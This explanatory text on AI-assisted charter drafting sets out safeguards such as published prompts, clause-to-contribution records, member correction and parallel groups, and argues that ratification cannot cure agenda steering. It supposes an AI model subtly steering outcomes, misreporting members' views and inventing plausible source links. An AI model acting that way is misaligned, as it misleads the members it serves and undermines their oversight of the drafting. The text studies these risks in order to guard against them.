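The OECD collected these cases by desk research and says its findings do not generalise. Many of the figures are estimates by the organisations involved. The report also gives the size of the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly as 5,734 members instead of 200, which shows that human summaries can contain errors.

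### Safeguards

Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy, though most of the remedies have had little testing in constitution-making.

The easiest safeguard is for the committee to publish the exact prompt, the model's name and version, and the date before each use. When the prompt or model changes, the committee runs an old transcript through the new set-up so that members can compare the results. This exposes slanted prompts and changes of model, but makes the system a little easier to game. Publication is practical, since the Netherlands has kept a public register of government algorithms since 2022, with guidance on how to object to a decision based on one. However, the OECD gives no evidence on whether the register has changed how officials behave.

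A record that links each clause to the contributions behind it makes it harder for drafters to ignore people or choose only convenient input. The entry for a clause on repairs might show that contributions 14, 31 and 52 asked for a limit, number 31 suggested 10 per cent, the figure of 25 per cent first appeared in the model's second draft, and the committee kept it by three votes to two. Readers could then see that no member had proposed 25 per cent. Someone has to make the entry when the committee decides, because a model asked to supply the links later may produce plausible but wrong ones. Keeping the record takes hours of clerical work and can expose people who spoke in confidence. It also appears to be untested as a protection against steering.

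The people whose views are summarised can correct misreporting. Each member receives the sentence that describes their view, next to their own words, and can accept, reword or reject it. The committee should not treat silence as acceptance. In the closest test, Tessler and colleagues ran a critique round with the Habermas Machine, but they measured approval of a group statement, not whether each person recognised their own view in it. Correction also takes time, so members with little of it will leave more errors uncorrected.

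A human facilitator who can overrule the AI protects against mistakes during a meeting and gives members somebody to hold responsible. However, the facilitator may accept the AI's output because it seems impartial, a tendency called automation bias. To guard against this, the chair can write a few lines about the meeting before reading the system's summary, then compare the two. The chair also signs the final version and logs every change, because chairs have biases too. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials relying on a flawed system wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud, and the government eventually fell. Trained facilitators are expensive. Consult's analysts wanted more control, which is a reason to provide it, but no experiment described here measures how often a facilitator who can overrule the AI catches an error.

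Parallel groups help detect a bias that nobody inside a single group would notice. The committee randomly assigns members to groups that use the AI, a different model or only a human facilitator. It gives every group the same question and compares what they write before merging anything. At least one group should work without AI, since models trained on similar text may share a bias. Researchers use such comparisons to measure steering, but they have not shown that the method protects a real drafting process, and it requires more facilitators. Even a cooperative too small to measure a slight shift would notice if only the groups using one particular model mentioned moderators.

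Dissenting reports counter false consensus. Members who oppose a clause explain why in their own words, without edits by the committee or the AI system, and voters receive the explanation with the ballot. The form is familiar from courts, which have long published dissenting opinions, but its effect on AI-assisted drafting is unknown. The charter could lose some votes, presumably because the dissent told voters something that the official summary left out.

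Ratification stops a committee from imposing a text that members reject. It works best when members first vote separately on each disputed clause, against at least one alternative, and then on the whole charter. This takes longer and may produce clauses that do not fit together, so someone has to check the text before the final vote. Countries have plenty of experience with constitutional referendums, but very little with ones on texts that an AI system helped to write.

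### Why ratification cannot cure a steered process

In a final vote, members compare the charter with having no charter, not with the one they would have written if nobody had steered them. Suppose the board may currently spend 30 per cent of the budget on repairs without asking. Twenty members want a limit of 5 per cent, twenty want 10 and twenty want 15, and everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own figure.

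| Members' preferred limit | Distance from 10% | Distance from 25% | Distance from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (20 members) | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10% (20 members) | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 15% (20 members) | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If the ballot offers only 25 per cent or the current 30, all 60 members vote for 25, even though all 60 would have preferred 10. The vote is free, fair and unanimous, but whoever wrote the proposal left 10 off the ballot. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). The worse the existing arrangement is, the more freedom the proposer has, and communities often write constitutions because the existing arrangement is bad.

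Voting on a whole charter adds to the problem, because members who dislike the repairs clause may accept it to get the rest. Steering can also change what members want before they vote, so the ballot accurately records opinions that the system helped to form. Members might not notice this influence. In the charity experiment, people tended to prefer having a facilitator even though the facilitators appeared to have shifted some of the money. Parisi and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating outcomes, behaviour and participants' perceptions separately; a yes vote is mostly evidence about perceptions.

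Human drafters have always had this power. James Madison and his colleagues also offered Americans a finished text, and the state conventions had to accept or reject it as a whole, although several ratified while urging amendments. But AI could make the problem worse. If hundreds of associations draft with the same model, its tendency to suggest a certain spending limit could spread to all of them, and each would see only its own successful vote.

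Ratification is still worth having because drafters who expect a vote must think about what members will accept, and a badly slanted text may fail. To catch subtler steering, members need real alternatives on the ballot and a way to reopen a clause if they later find a fault. The charter could let any ten members demand a new vote within two years if the record shows that a summary misreported what people said or that the committee used an unpublished prompt. A simple majority should be enough to replace the clause in that vote, since requiring the usual 40 votes would protect the results of the steering.
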